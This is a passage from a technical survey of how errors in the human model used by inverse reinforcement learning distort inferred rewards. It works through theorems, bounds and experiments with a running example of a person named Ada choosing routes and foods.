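Making rewards depend only on the state and the action rules out next-state redistribution within a single step, but rewards can still be redistributed across two steps. Suppose Ada buys a surprise bag in one step and eats its contents in the next, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 50% chance of cherries. The reward for buying the bag and the reward for eating cherries from it each depend only on a state and an action. Adding 450 to the first and subtracting 1,000 from the second leaves the bag's expected value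 unchanged, since 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 450. If the true chance of cherries is 51%, the same changes lower the bag's expected value by 9.

Capping the size of rewards limits the error more effectively. In the three-state example, suppose the learner knows that every reward is between −20 and 20. The most extreme solution it can find is then −9.4 for entering the park and 20 for reaching the shop from there. At the true rate of 0.96, this makes the park route worth 9.8, which is still less than the road. The theorem holds even with the cap, because the inferred reward could reverse the preference of a person who was nearly indifferent between the two routes. But the cap confines reversals to choices between options of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice loses little. STARC distance doesn't reflect this, because it divides out the scale of the reward.

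Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version of their analysis. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of lying in some set of plausible rewards, and the learner always picks from that set when it can. If the human model is robust within the set, the learner has at least a 95% chance of being close to the truth. A developer would want this kind of statement, but it requires a realistic distribution of human rewards, and they leave the detailed analysis to future work.

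*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a more favourable result for the entropy model. If a reward close to the true one would explain the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a Boltzmann or entropy learner stays within a given STARC error exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within that distance of the true one.

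Whether a small error in the human model is dangerous depends on the kind of error. Ada's discount rate of 0.96 does little harm to a learner that assumes 0.95 and knows what the shop is worth, because a reward of 0.1 for entering the park accounts for the difference. Her habit of walking through the park on 73% of days does more harm, because the only rewards that explain it rank the park above the road.

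## When does a better human model guarantee a better reward?

Alongside their negative result, Hong and colleagues proved a positive one, which limits the error in the inferred reward in terms of the error in the human model. Let θ\* be the person's true reward parameters and θ̃ the ones that the learner infers. Let π\* be the person's actual behaviour and π̃ the assumed model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

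The right-hand side compares what the person does with what the model predicts for someone with her true reward. It averages over the states she visits, so a wrong prediction in a state she rarely visits adds little to it.

The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The log-probability of each action must curve downward in the reward parameters, in every direction, by at least c:

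$$\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta') \le \log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta) + \nabla_\theta\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) - \frac{c}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

If the curvature is strong, parameters far from the best fit explain the behaviour much worse, so the inferred parameters can be far from the true ones only if the human model is badly wrong. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the reward error, so a more accurate human model can still give a less accurate reward, as long as each model's reward error stays within its limit.

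### A short proof

The theorem has a short proof if the data are unlimited. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a|s; θ) over the states the person visits and the actions she takes there.

1. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ̃ that minimises L.
2. As shown earlier, L(θ) equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between her behaviour and the model's prediction for θ. At θ\*, this divergence is the one in the theorem. Call it D. At θ̃ the divergence is at least 0, so L(θ\*) − L(θ̃) is at most D.
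3. L curves upward by at least c and has its minimum at θ̃, so L(θ\*) − L(θ̃) is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².
4. Putting the last two steps together gives ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c)D.

Only the assumed model has to be log-concave. The person's real errors can take any form, and the model doesn't have to fit them exactly. This is an advantage over the definition Skalse and Abate use, which requires some reward to reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

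The published proof differs from the short one and contains a mistake. At one step, Hong and colleagues drop the average log-ratio of true to assumed probabilities at the inferred parameters, because they treat it as a KL divergence, which can't be negative. It would be a KL divergence if the actions came from someone with the inferred reward. But they come from someone with the true reward, so the term can be negative. For example, suppose a bag of cherries is worth 4 to Ada and her β is 0.5, but the learner assumes β is 1 and infers a value of 2. The term is then −0.067. The short proof shows that the conclusion is still correct for unlimited data.

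With a finite sample, the bound can't hold for the total error. Even when the human model is exactly right and D is 0, an estimate from 100 choices will miss the true value.

### What the constant c hides

For a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, the log-probability of either option has a second derivative of −p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing it, so c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) across the rewards the learner considers.

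| Largest difference in reward | Smallest p(1 − p) | 2/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 301 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 44,000 |

If the rewards have no limit, no positive c works, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is because a small change in choice rates can correspond to a large change in the inferred rewards, which is also why Ada's lapses were so damaging.

Ada's 2% lapses show how much the constant matters. For the small bag, worth 4, the divergence between her behaviour and the model is 0.0023. If the learner considers only values between −4 and 4, then 2/c is 113 and the theorem limits the error to 0.51. The actual error is 0.44, so the bound is fairly tight. For the large bag, worth 8, the divergence is still only 0.025. But the learner now has to consider values up to 8, so 2/c is about 6,000 and the theorem allows an error of 12, which is large enough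 for the learner to infer that Ada dislikes cherries. The actual error is 3.4.

With more options, the curvature depends on how much the choice varies. The logarithm of the denominator in the Boltzmann formula is called *log-sum-exp*. Its second derivative is the covariance of the choice, a fact that *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance and scenery. A choice gives information about a feature's weight only if the options differ in that feature and the person doesn't always pick the same option.

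The log-probability of a single choice among k options can curve in at most k − 1 directions, so the condition often fails if taken literally. For example, when Ada chooses between a small bag and nothing, her choice depends only on the small bag's value, so its log-probability has no curvature in the large bag's value. The short proof still holds because it only needs the average log-probability over all her choices to curve.

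When Ada also sometimes chose between the two bags, the learner inferred values of 3.27 and 6.55 instead of 4 and 8. The average divergence is 0.010, and the average loss curves enough between the inferred and true values to make 2/c about 860. The theorem therefore limits the combined error in the two values to 2.9, and the actual error is 1.6.

### Where log-concavity fails

Hong and colleagues give a small grid problem in which log-concavity fails. It can fail whenever the value of an action depends on what the person chooses later.

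Suppose a park has a pond worth θ to Ada and a bandstand worth −θ, while staying at home is worth 0. She will visit whichever of the two she prefers, so without discounting the park is worth |θ| to her. A camera at the gate records that she goes in on 88% of days. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, this fits θ = 2 and θ = −2 equally well. The log-probability of entering is lowest at θ = 0 and rises on both sides, so it can't be concave. The human model is exactly right here and D is 0, but the learner may still infer a θ that is off by 4.

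A second camera at the pond would resolve the ambiguity and, under the maximal causal entropy model, restore log-concavity. Ada has three possible walks, with total rewards of 0, θ and −θ, and the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The log-probability of each whole walk is therefore concave in θ, even though the log-probability of the first step isn't.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a more general version of this result for the entropy model, with rewards that are weighted sums of features. With unlimited data, the average loss is convex however the person behaves, and it is flat in a direction only if changing the weights in that direction leaves the predicted behaviour the same. The short proof therefore works without strong log-concavity. It is enough that the weights are bounded and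 that no two sets of weights predict the same behaviour, and these conditions are easier to interpret. The proof now uses the KL divergence between distributions over whole trajectories.

With finite data and random transitions, the likelihood of the recorded trajectories isn't convex in general, so an algorithm may stop at a poor fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this by choosing the reward that minimises the gap between the value of the recorded behaviour and the best possible value, with the bonus for randomness included in both. This loss is always convex. They prove that, with n recorded trajectories, the squared distance between the estimate and the best-fitting weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, if distance is weighted more heavily in directions where the loss curves more.

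If the human model is false, however, the best-fitting reward weights aren't the true ones. More data shrinks only part of the total error, and the theorem of Hong and colleagues bounds the rest.

### Bounds for wrong discount rates and transitions

To apply the theorem, a developer needs to know the divergence D, which depends on the person's unknown true behaviour. Hong and colleagues derive two corollaries that replace D with errors in specific parts of the human model. If the learner assumes the wrong transition probabilities for the person's planning, the limit on the reward error is proportional to the largest mistake in those probabilities. If it assumes the wrong discount rate, the limit is proportional to the difference between the assumed and actual rates.

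These limits can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.96, the second corollary guarantees only that the divergence is at most 40. Even a model that gave each action a 25% probability regardless of reward would never have a divergence above ln 4, or about 1.39.

A direct calculation gives a tighter bound, but still not a reassuring one. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 20 in total with a discount factor of 0.95 and 25 with 0.96, so action values can differ by at most 5. With β = 1, log-probabilities can then differ by at most 10, so the divergence is also at most 10.

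The actual divergence is often far smaller. When Ada discounts at 0.96 and the learner assumes 0.95, the learner predicts that someone with her true reward would take the road 62% of the time, but she takes it 60% of the time, a divergence of 0.0012. Suppose the only unknown is her reward for entering the park, which the learner assumes is between −1 and 1. Then 2/c is 13.4, and the theorem limits the error to 0.13. The learner infers 0.1 when the true value is 0, so the theorem's limit is close to the actual error in this case, and nearly all the looseness in the bound comes from the corollary.

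### Why the positive and negative theorems don't conflict

Hong and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the inferred reward that shrinks to zero as the mistake in the discount rate shrinks. But Skalse and Abate prove that any mistake in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a STARC error of 0.5 or more. Both results can be true because the proofs rest on different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
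|---|---|---|
| Rewards considered | A family with enough curvature | All reward functions |
| Best-fitting reward | Unique | Any of infinitely many |
| Measure of error | Plain distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| Scope | Average over the states one person visits | Every possible true reward |

Ada's walk fits either description, depending on what the learner already knows. When only the reward for entering the park was unknown, the error was 0.1. If the learner also doesn't know how much she enjoys reaching the shop from the park, potential shaping can raise one reward and lower the other without changing the predicted behaviour. This is how the negative theorem produces rewards such as −949.9 and 1,010. The loss is flat in this direction, so c is 0 and the positive theorem gives no limit on the error.

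Making the best fit unique removes the extreme solutions but doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose the learner also watches Ada in a second town, where the road still takes one step but the path through the park takes one step longer. At her true rate the park route is worth 9.6 in the first town and 9.216 in the second. If reaching the shop from the park has the same reward in both towns, the learner has two equations for two unknowns:

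$$r_{\text{enter}} + 0.95\,r_{\text{shop}} = 9.6 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{enter}} + 0.9025\,r_{\text{shop}} = 9.216$$

The only solution is 1.92 for entering the park and 8.08 for reaching the shop, whereas the true rewards are 0 and 10. On a day when the shop is closed, the learner would send Ada for a walk in the park that is worth nothing to her. The two towns are so similar that the loss is almost flat, and 2/c is about 30,000. The divergence is only 0.0025, but the theorem's bound on the error is about 9, and the actual error is 2.7. A mistake of 0.01 in the discount rate causes this large error, even without extreme rewards or ties.

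The choice of distance matters even when the reward has a single unknown. Suppose Ada gets a reward of 0.35 for entering the park, which makes the road worth 10 to her and the park route 9.95. The learner assumes a rate of 0.95 and infers a reward of 0.45. If the developers later correct the rate to 0.96, the learner values the park route at 10.05 and sends her through the park, so she loses 0.05 per walk. The plain error is still 0.1, but the STARC distance at the corrected rate is 1 because the learner now ranks her two routes in the wrong order.

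A limit on the plain error also limits the STARC distance when the true reward isn't close to trivial. The STARC distance is at most the plain distance between the two reward functions, divided by the length of the true reward function after STARC's first step. So a positive theorem is possible under STARC too, but only for people who aren't nearly indifferent.

The theorems differ in what counts as a failure. Hong and colleagues limit the error in the inferred reward separately for each person, and the limit is small if her behaviour is close to what the model predicts for her. Skalse and Abate count a model as failing if it gives a bad result in even one case.

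#### How strong are the objections to the positive theorem?

Besides the objection to plain distance described earlier, Skalse and Abate criticize the theorem for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. They also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition". Hong and colleagues leave open whether to expect it in typical problems, and they acknowledge these points as limitations for later work to remove.

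The objections about uniqueness and log-concavity overlap considerably, since a flat direction in the loss violates both conditions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result also makes log-concavity easier to interpret, at least for the entropy model, because it relates the curvature to whether behaviour can identify the reward. The objections are decisive if the reward can be any function of state, action and next state, because potential shaping then always leaves flat directions. They are weaker if the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. A developer can then calculate the curvature before collecting any data, which would have revealed the problem with the two towns.

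The objection to plain distance is correct, but STARC has the opposite weakness, as the example of Ada's two nearly equal routes showed. Developers of a value learner would usually care more about regret, which neither theorem bounds directly.

### A bias that more data cannot remove

The transfer result mentioned earlier, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, does measure performance. The learner has a set of environments, such as mazes with different walls, and chooses where to watch an expert next. It then uses the inferred reward to plan in each environment. The score is the largest shortfall from the best achievable value in any of the environments. Value here means true reward plus the entropy model's bonus for randomness.

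The main analysis assumes that the expert fits the entropy model exactly, with a known noise level. An appendix relaxes this. The expert may instead behave, in every environment, as the model predicts for some other reward close to the true one. Let ε be the most that the expert's own behaviour falls short of the best achievable value in any of the environments. Up to constant factors, the learner's shortfall is then at most

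$$\text{estimation error} + \varepsilon$$

The estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but the second term stays the same. The demonstrations are exactly what a correct model would predict for the other reward, so more of them only bring the learner closer to that reward. A policy planned from that reward loses as much as the expert does by acting on it.

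A wrong noise level is one example, since it has the same effect as rescaling the reward. In this case, the paper's limit on ε grows with the square of the mismatch, so doubling the mismatch from 10% to 20% quadruples the limit.

The result avoids the factor of 2/c, which made the earlier bound loose. An error in the reward matters here only as far as it changes the policy, so errors along directions in which the loss is nearly flat do little harm in the environments the learner has watched. Those errors may matter a great deal in a new environment. The paper also adds a term for parts of the reward that none of the watched environments reveals, and that term doesn't shrink with more demonstrations either.

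The assumption of a single nearby reward is demanding, because that one reward must explain the expert's mistakes in every environment. Ada's habit of walking through the park on 73% of days doesn't meet this requirement. In her own streets, where γ is 0.9 and the road is worth 1 more than the park route, a reward of 2 for entering the park explains the habit. If roadworks make the road take two steps, both routes are worth 9, and the same habit implies a reward of only 1. The paper's experiments don't test how much such failures matter, because the simulated experts all follow the entropy model exactly.

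The guarantee is also relative to the expert's performance. Such a guarantee is enough for a robot that has to copy a skilled operator in a new workshop, because the operator's ε is small. It is less useful for a value learner, which people would want to outperform them. If someone is bad at getting what she wants, ε is large, and the learner may do about as badly on her behalf.

A learner can even do worse than Ada, because the guarantee covers only a learner that acts with the randomness the model assumes. In her own streets, Ada's habit loses her an average of 0.73 in reward per walk. A learner that copied the model's randomness would take her through the park on 73% of days and lose the same amount. One that always takes the route with the highest inferred reward would take her through the park every day and lose 1 per walk.

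## How large are the errors in experiments?

The theorems give upper limits and worst cases, which may be far from the usual error. To measure the usual error, researchers need to know the true reward, which they can't observe directly in a real person. Asking people isn't a reliable solution, because biases may affect their answers too, as Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality*. Most experiments therefore simulate the person, or give a real person a goal to pursue. Four studies from 2019 to 2022 used these approaches to test different kinds of mistake in the human model, and they reached quite different conclusions about how much the mistakes matter.

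### When only one number is unknown

Hong and colleagues tested their positive theorem on three gridworlds, each eight squares by four, with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1. An agent that enters the waypoint or the lava stays there. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the correct discount factor is 0.98. The learner is given everything except the value of the goal, which is assumed to be between 1 and 4.

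Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, so they set out for the distant goal when the waypoint was closer and safer. Others discounted the future too steeply and stopped at the waypoint. The learner's model of human behaviour included neither bias. In both cases, the error in the inferred value rose smoothly with the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and that model.

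An error that grows smoothly can still become large. Suppose the goal has a reward of 3 and is ten steps further away than the waypoint, which has a reward of 1, and each gives its reward once. A person with discount factor γ compares 3γ¹⁰ with 1. To explain her choices, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 must infer a goal reward of 3 × (γ/0.98)¹⁰.

| Person's discount factor | Inferred value of the goal (true value 3) |
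|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.00 |
| 0.97 | 2.71 |
| 0.95 | 2.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |

Hong and colleagues describe the relationship as sub-linear, meaning that the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The set-up may partly explain this, because the true value is 3 and the candidates run from 1 to 4, so the error can't exceed 2 however bad the human model is.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer one unknown number, the pad's horizontal position, from 10,000 actions at a time. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways. Others were only partly trained, to imitate people still learning the game.

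A player frozen partway through training is easier to interpret than a real beginner, who improves while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses beginners whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. An observer can do nearly as well as such a beginner by copying her latest choice. But no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the whole reward function, however long it watches. If Ada settles on cherries, for example, she may never reveal whether she prefers plums to turnips. If the beginner is Boltzmann-rational and her own estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, however, the observer can recover the rewards from the overall frequencies of her choices, after fixing the rewards' total.

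#### The test with ten people

Hong and colleagues also recorded games by ten people using simplified controls, and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated this cloned policy as the true human behaviour. They gave the learner a series of human models, each following the cloned policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α rose, the divergence and the reward error both fell. The pattern was similar when they kept the learner's model near-optimal and varied the mix in the demonstrator's policy instead.

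This is weaker evidence about people than it may appear. At α = 1 the learner's model is exactly right, so the error should vanish given enough data, and each step towards α = 1 moves the model directly towards the correct one. A team improving a real human model doesn't know what the correct model is, and may fix one bias while leaving another that used to offset it. Cloning one policy from ten people also averages out the differences between them.

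The more serious limitation is that the learner inferred a single number in every task. With the waypoint fixed at 1, the learner can't get the scale of the rewards wrong, and it can't use potential shaping to trade one unknown reward against another. In the earlier example of Ada's walks in two towns, which had only two unknown rewards, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor shifted each of them by 1.92. Hong and colleagues also don't report the curvature constant c for any task, so the results don't show how close the errors came to the theorem's limit.

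### When the learner mistakes a bias for noise

The results in *Human irrationality* are much less reassuring. Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight departures from perfect choice, each changing one part of the equation for action values. Some simulated people chose with Boltzmann noise. Others misjudged their control over events, were too optimistic or pessimistic, weighed losses differently from gains, or cared only about the most intense moment. The other three departures made people short-sighted in different ways.

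The main tests used 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The learner observed up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and a learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 rewards scores ln 64, or 4.16.

A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 did far worse than one that knew the person's bias, and could even do worse than one that ignored the behaviour altogether. The gap between the first two learners was much larger than the differences between biases when the learner knew which bias the person had. A simulated driving task gave the same result.

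Data can make a learner's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to Ada valuing a distant treat 1 more or 1 less than a nearby one, which gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Ada prefers the distant treat but takes the nearby one because she is short-sighted. As with her mistaken choice of plums earlier, the harm depends on β. The log loss rises to 10 with β = 10, but only to 1.31 with β = 1.

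Some of the damage in the experiment may therefore come from the high β rather than from the Boltzmann formula. The Boltzmann learner in *Human irrationality* could not estimate β from the person's behaviour, and doing so removed most of the regret in one of Ghosal and colleagues' tests. The experiment shows that a Boltzmann learner that assumes a high β can do very badly, but one that assumed a lower β might have lost much less.

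In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough for the learner to improve, even without knowing the bias's strength. A learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a few steps ahead, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) had found a much smaller benefit from modelling biases, but its learner had to work out the bias from data.

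#### How a known bias can reveal more than perfect choices

If the learner knows the bias, biased behaviour can be better evidence than perfect behaviour. Suppose the shop offers Ada a bag of cherries worth either 1 or 4 to her. A perfect chooser takes it every time whichever value is right, so the learner cannot tell the value from her choices. A Boltzmann-rational Ada with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 98% if it is worth 4, so the learner can eventually tell which value is right. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some problems Boltzmann behaviour identifies the reward completely while perfect behaviour gives no information about it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes perfect experts from its guarantees for the same reason.

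Short-sighted planning can also make rewards easier to infer. In one gridworld, a large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice and a small one is nearby. A perfect planner makes the detour to the large reward whether the small one is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth anything, so her route shows which of the two values it has.

In the driving task, a simulated driver merges between two other cars. The learner is given the number of steps ahead that the driver plans, but has to infer which of four possible weights she puts on keeping up her speed.

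| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A learner that considers the four weights equally likely has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver who plans seven steps ahead reveals almost nothing about her weight, because she merges in much the same way whatever it is. The figures for the other two drivers are almost exactly what would result if three-step planning split the four weights into two pairs and five-step planning separated one weight from the other three. Short-sighted drivers therefore reveal more, but one who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake.

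In the random problems, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative about the reward than perfect behaviour. Optimism was the most informative, followed by the "illusion of control" model at a setting where people believe they have less control than they do. The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This would help only if the learner had an accurate model of the bias, and it could make the inferred reward less accurate if the learner assumed Boltzmann noise.

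### When the learner is wrong about the options

People can also choose well from the options they notice but miss better ones. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't seen the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

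Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes by whether the person considered the best option and by how the options she considered overlap with those the learner assumes. The table illustrates their five classes with Ada's foods, worth 3 (cherries), 2 (plums) and 0 (turnips). Ada always picks the best food she considers. The last column gives the average regret they measured in gridworlds.

| Class | Ada considers | Learner assumes | Learner concludes | Mean regret |
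|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | all three | cherries, plums | cherries beat plums (true) | 0.04 |
| A2 | cherries, plums | all three | cherries beat plums and turnips (true) | −0.04 |
| A3 | cherries, plums | cherries, turnips | cherries beat turnips (true) | −0.001 |
| B2 | plums, turnips | all three | plums beat cherries (false) and turnips (true) | 0.23 |
| B3 | plums, turnips | cherries, plums | plums beat cherries (false) | 2.06 |

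The experiment used four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The learner had to infer how much the person disliked lava and how much she minded each extra step. It saw only one route, the best of her options, and then planned its own. Each class had 24 cases. Regret here is measured against a learner that knows the person's real options, so it can be negative if a wrong assumption happens to help.

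The errors in the A classes are mild because the person picks the best option, so every comparison the learner draws from her choice is true. The learner may still misjudge how strong her preferences are, and the largest regret in class A3 was 1.17. In the B classes she overlooked the best option, and the learner treats it as rejected. If the learner's set contains the worse options that she did reject, as in B2, these partly correct the mistake. In B3 the route she chose can be the worst in the learner's set, and the learner then infers the opposite of what she wants. In one example, it infers that she likes both lava and long journeys.

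Regret varied widely around these averages. The median was 0 in every class, because the wrong beliefs often led to the same route as the right ones. The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, half of the class's total.

Classes A1 and A2 have exactly opposite averages because swapping the two sets of options turns one into the other. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either set. If assuming the smaller set when the person chose from the larger one lowers the learner's reward, then assuming the larger set when the person chose from the smaller one raises it by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. In practice they probably aren't, since people often overlook options and a learner with the full list will usually assume they considered too many.

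Freedman and colleagues still advise designers to err toward assuming a large set, because this makes B3 less likely. The advice is sensible for rare disasters, but it makes B2 more likely, and B2 isn't always mild. In a B2 case where the shopper noticed only one packet of peanuts, that packet is the only option in her set. The set then contains no worse option to correct the learner, which still concludes the reverse of the truth.

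They also tested a plausible human bias. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" sounds like the place to stop. Every such route crossed lava, whereas a better route avoided both the lava and the goal. The learner assumed she had considered and rejected the better route, and the learner's regret was 0.67. In the other tests, the researchers drew the sets of options at random, so the averages don't show how often real oversights would fall into each class.

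### When the learner is wrong about whether the person is teaching

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently from someone who is just doing a task. Suppose Ada walks across a park while a robot watches to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The grass and the pavement are equally quick routes. If the grass is allowed, a *literal* Ada uses either with equal probability, but a *pedagogic* Ada, who wants to teach the robot, always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

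The robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees Ada on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it raises the probability to two thirds. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain, which is wrong whenever the grass is allowed and a literal Ada takes the pavement by chance. The opposite mistake is less serious, because a robot that assumes Ada is literal when she is teaching still reaches the right conclusion, but with too little confidence.

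Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general version. Let U be the payoff that the person and the learner share, such as the accuracy of the inferred reward. Its two subscripts describe first the person and then the learner, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. A pedagogic learner is one that assumes the person is teaching. Then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

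The first inequality holds because the pedagogic learner is the best response to a pedagogic person, so a literal learner can't do better. The second holds because a pedagogic person teaches a literal learner at least as well as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal learner is the best response to a literal person, so a pedagogic learner can't do better.

The ranking shows that a literal learner has the better worst case, but not that it does better on average, because part of the gap between the two mismatched pairs comes from a pedagogic person being a better teacher. Suppose that with a pedagogic person, the pedagogic learner is right 100% of the time and the literal learner 60%. With a literal person, the pedagogic learner is right 50% of the time and the literal learner 55%. These figures satisfy the ranking, but if both kinds of people are equally common, the pedagogic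 learner is right 75% of the time and the literal learner only 57.5%.

#### What happened with real people

The evidence from real people favours the literal learner more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people recruited online. Participants moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. They earned two cents per point. In half of the experiment, people played an ordinary game. In the other half, they were told that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points.

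As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with pedagogic people, who were trying to teach. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner with pedagogic people, although that difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic learner should have done better with them, as it did in simulations.

One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal learner's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, since the pedagogic learner was still more accurate than the literal one in the simulation. Real people must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways that reduced the pedagogic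 learner's accuracy more.

They also tried a model in which a person switches between literal and pedagogic behaviour from step to step. Mixing in even 1% of one kind of behaviour made the model fit people's routes far better than a model with only the other kind. As with Ada's lapses, this is probably because each pure model assigns almost zero probability to some actions that people do take. But the learner inferred rewards no more accurately with the better-fitting model.

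This suggests that a human model can become better at predicting behaviour without becoming better at revealing rewards. A model might predict Ada's walking pace perfectly, for example, but be wrong about how her wishes affect her route. Milli and Dragan prove that the two can even move in opposite directions, using nine observations of two kinds of people. The model that predicts the behaviour better gives the true kinds a joint probability of 1/8, and the worse predictor gives them 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints a smaller figure for the second model that would undo the result, but its own definitions give 4/27.)

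Their example depends on a second mistake, the learner's assumption that both kinds of people are equally common when one is twice as common as the other. The better predictor matches the observed frequencies exactly, but the worse predictor's error happens to offset this mistake. A designer can't usually count on errors offsetting each other, but the example shows why fixing one part of a human model may make the inferred reward worse.

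Researchers still build learners that assume people are teaching. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) interprets each of the user's actions as chosen partly to inform a simpler robot. By Milli and Dragan's argument, researchers should test this robot on users who ignore it and just do the task.

### Demonstrations that point to the wrong place

*Supervised Reward Inference* reports newer measurements on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. In the hardest version, every demonstration circles the mirror image of the target instead of the target. A score of 1 means the arm is at the target, and 0 means it is no closer on average than when it started.

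| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 0.96 |
| Learned from other tasks how demonstrations relate to rewards | 0.93 |
| Adversarial IRL, which assumes near-optimal demonstrations | −1.58 |

A score of −1.58 means that the arm was on average about 2.6 times as far from the target as at the start. The score of 0.93 shows that the demonstrations contained enough information to find the target, but adversarial IRL interpreted them with the wrong model. This supports the claim in *Human irrationality* that a systematic bias does little harm if the learner has the right model of it.

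The comparison is rather unfair to adversarial IRL, which had data only from the task at hand, while the method that scored 0.93 was trained on 1,280 tasks with known rewards. The paper also notes that these robot tasks may violate other assumptions of the standard methods, which could explain some of their very low scores. The test was artificial too, since hardly anyone would demonstrate a target by circling its mirror image. In a more natural test, the arm gestured by reaching towards the place where an object should go, without ever picking the object up. Adversarial IRL scored about 0 on this test, and the trained method scored 0.82.

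### What predicts a large error?

The size of a person's bias does not reliably predict the error it causes in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues tested the same false belief about slipping in three gridworlds, and it caused a larger error in one than in the other two. Actual and predicted behaviour also diverged more in that gridworld, so the divergence predicted the reward error better than the false belief did.

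But divergence doesn't show the direction of the error. Classes B2 and B3 can differ only in whether the learner has the information that turnips were available, and this determines whether its conclusion is partly or wholly false. The largest errors occurred when some wrong reward explained the person's mistake better than the true reward did. They were worse when the learner was also confident, because it assumed a high β or assumed that the person was choosing each step to teach.

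These severe errors came from badly wrong human models. If Ada always picks plums because she hasn't noticed the cherries, a learner with β = 1 that assumes she saw both expects her to pick plums only 27% of the time. The divergence is ln(1/0.27), or about 1.3. In the earlier shower example, a divergence of 0.0008 was enough to make the learner infer that Ada preferred hot water when she preferred cold. None of the four studies found such a small divergence causing such a severe error, but none of them tested conditions where this was likely to happen.

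| What the negative theorem needs | Closest experiment | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A habit at exactly the observed actions | Lunar Lander with continuous controls | A narrow habit and a small sample (it had 10,000 actions) |
| Rewards between which the person is almost indifferent | None | A measure of error that ignores scale, such as STARC distance |
| A slightly wrong discount rate and a reward of any form | Short-sighted people in gridworlds | Extreme rewards among the candidates |
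| Slightly wrong transition probabilities and a reward of any form | People who misjudge the risk of slipping | Extreme rewards among the candidates |

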